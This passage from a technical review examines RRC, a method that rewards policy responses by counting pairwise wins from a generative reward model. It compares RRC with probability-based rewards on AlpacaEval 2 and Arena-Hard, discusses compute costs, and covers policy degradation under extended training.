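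The loss explains only part of the gap in ranking. The generative model was also trained to reproduce the raters' written explanations as reasoning before its verdict, while the discriminative model was trained only on the labels. The generative model therefore received more information about each pair, although Wang and colleagues call the comparison controlled. Surprisingly, even with this extra information, the generative model made hardly any difference to the policy.

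The usual reward, as in GRAM, is the probability that a response beats a reference answer. Their explanation is that once a model has written out its reasoning, the verdict is nearly settled, so this probability collapses towards 0 or 1. In a generative model that rates one response at a time, they found probabilities below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving only 11.7% in between.

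A second problem is that the probability measures how confident a judge is that one response is better, rather than how much better it is. If a response differs from the reference only by correcting a typo, a judge can be almost certain that it is better, though the improvement is slight. The judge will be less sure about a response that is much more helpful but contains one small mistake, even though it may be a far greater improvement.

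### Counting wins instead

RRC discards the probabilities and uses only the verdicts. In its basic form, the reward model compares every response in a GRPO group with every other. The reward for response $y_i$ is its number of wins times a constant $\alpha$, set to 0.1:

$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

In this example, response A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D. A, B and C all beat the reference answer, so their probabilities are close to 1. GRPO would compute the advantages below from each kind of reward.

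| Response | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.59 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but hardly distinguishes between A, B and C. With wins, it also learns to prefer A to B and B to C.

Generative judges can produce cycles, which make win counts uninformative. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C have two wins each. RRC can collect eight verdicts for each pair and record the vote counts. Suppose A beats B by seven votes to one, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three. The method fixes the clearest results first, A over B and then B over C. Together these imply that A is better than C, so the method overrules the narrow vote for C over A. Without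 this correction, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 0.6 points with a 3B reward model and 1.9 points with an 8B one.

When four responses have a consistent ranking, they always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether A is far better than B or almost identical to it. So the gaps between rewards don't reflect the gaps in quality, although Wang and colleagues want them to and argue that wins achieve this. If A, B and C were equally good and D was terrible, the collapsed probabilities in the table would be a more accurate reward than wins.

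The second version of RRC partly avoids this. It compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses, which a reference policy generated before training, and counts how many anchors the response beats. Two responses of similar quality can then beat the same number of anchors, while a much worse one may beat none. Since the anchors don't change, a response also doesn't lose reward when the rest of the group improves.

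### What the rankings gain and cost

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult prompts, for policies that reason before they answer. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.4% on Arena-Hard v2. The last column gives the total training time with the 8B reward model.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Hours |
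|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 30.5 | 7.0 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 8.0 | – |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 8.8 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

In the paper's headline results, the best version of RRC scores 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.8% and 8.0% for the stronger of the two probability methods on each benchmark. The Arena-Hard gain is 16 prompts out of 500, so it is less certain than the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Counting wins also preserved the policy's general knowledge. With the 8B reward model, the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, fell from 55.4% to 51.4% using verdict probabilities, but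 was 56.9% using wins against anchors with eight votes.

The third row is evidence that collapsed probabilities are not the main cause. The probabilities should be more spread out without written reasoning, but the AlpacaEval 2 result rose by only 1.0 point at 3B and fell by 0.7 points at 8B.

RRC's gain could also come from extra computation, since it queries the reward model more often. Wang and colleagues tested this at 3B by giving the probability method as many queries as RRC. Averaging the probabilities from repeated queries gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and a majority vote gave 32.8%, both well below RRC. So the gain doesn't come from the number of queries alone. It could still come from comparing each response with several others instead of a single reference. The paper doesn't report averaging the probabilities over the eight anchors, which would test that. It also doesn't report replacing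 the discriminative model's scores with ranks, which would test whether the policy simply learns better from evenly spaced rewards.

Comparing every pair of $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 28 for the eight used in the main experiments. With eight votes per comparison, eight responses require 224 votes, while a discriminative model needs eight passes. The paper describes this growth as $m \log m$, but its own formula is quadratic. *IRPM* (2026) also notes quadratic growth for pairwise generative models in general, and avoids it by training a generative model that scores one response at a time.

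With $n$ anchors, the number of comparisons is $m \times n$. This grows more slowly with $m$ than comparing every pair does, but it is smaller only when $n$ is below $(m-1)/2$. The main experiments use $m = n = 8$, so the anchors require 64 comparisons instead of 28. The reported training time is still shorter, at 10.6 hours against 13.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to writing the anchors in advance, which saves writing time but does not reduce the number of comparisons. The best version took 44% longer to train than the discriminative baseline and scored 8.1 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

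### When the policy outgrows its judge

RRC's final results come from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, so they don't show what happens if training goes on too long. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tracks the policies over time. A 4B policy trained with a trained 4B judge that reasons before its verdict reached a quality rating of 803, on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was worse at first but was ahead by that step, with a rating of 542.

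Judges that answered without reasoning did better in this experiment. With a trained judge of this kind, the policy peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf version, and the trained judge stayed ahead throughout. The reasoning judge had produced the higher peak off the shelf, but it lost that advantage after training. Although the experiment includes no discriminative model, it shows that writing out the reasoning can make a generative judge's reward worse.

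Accuracy on fixed pairs is an unreliable guide to these outcomes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with downstream performance, so a better benchmark may help. But any single score is hard to rely on, because in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* one judge looked better at the policies' peak and a different judge looked better at step 460.
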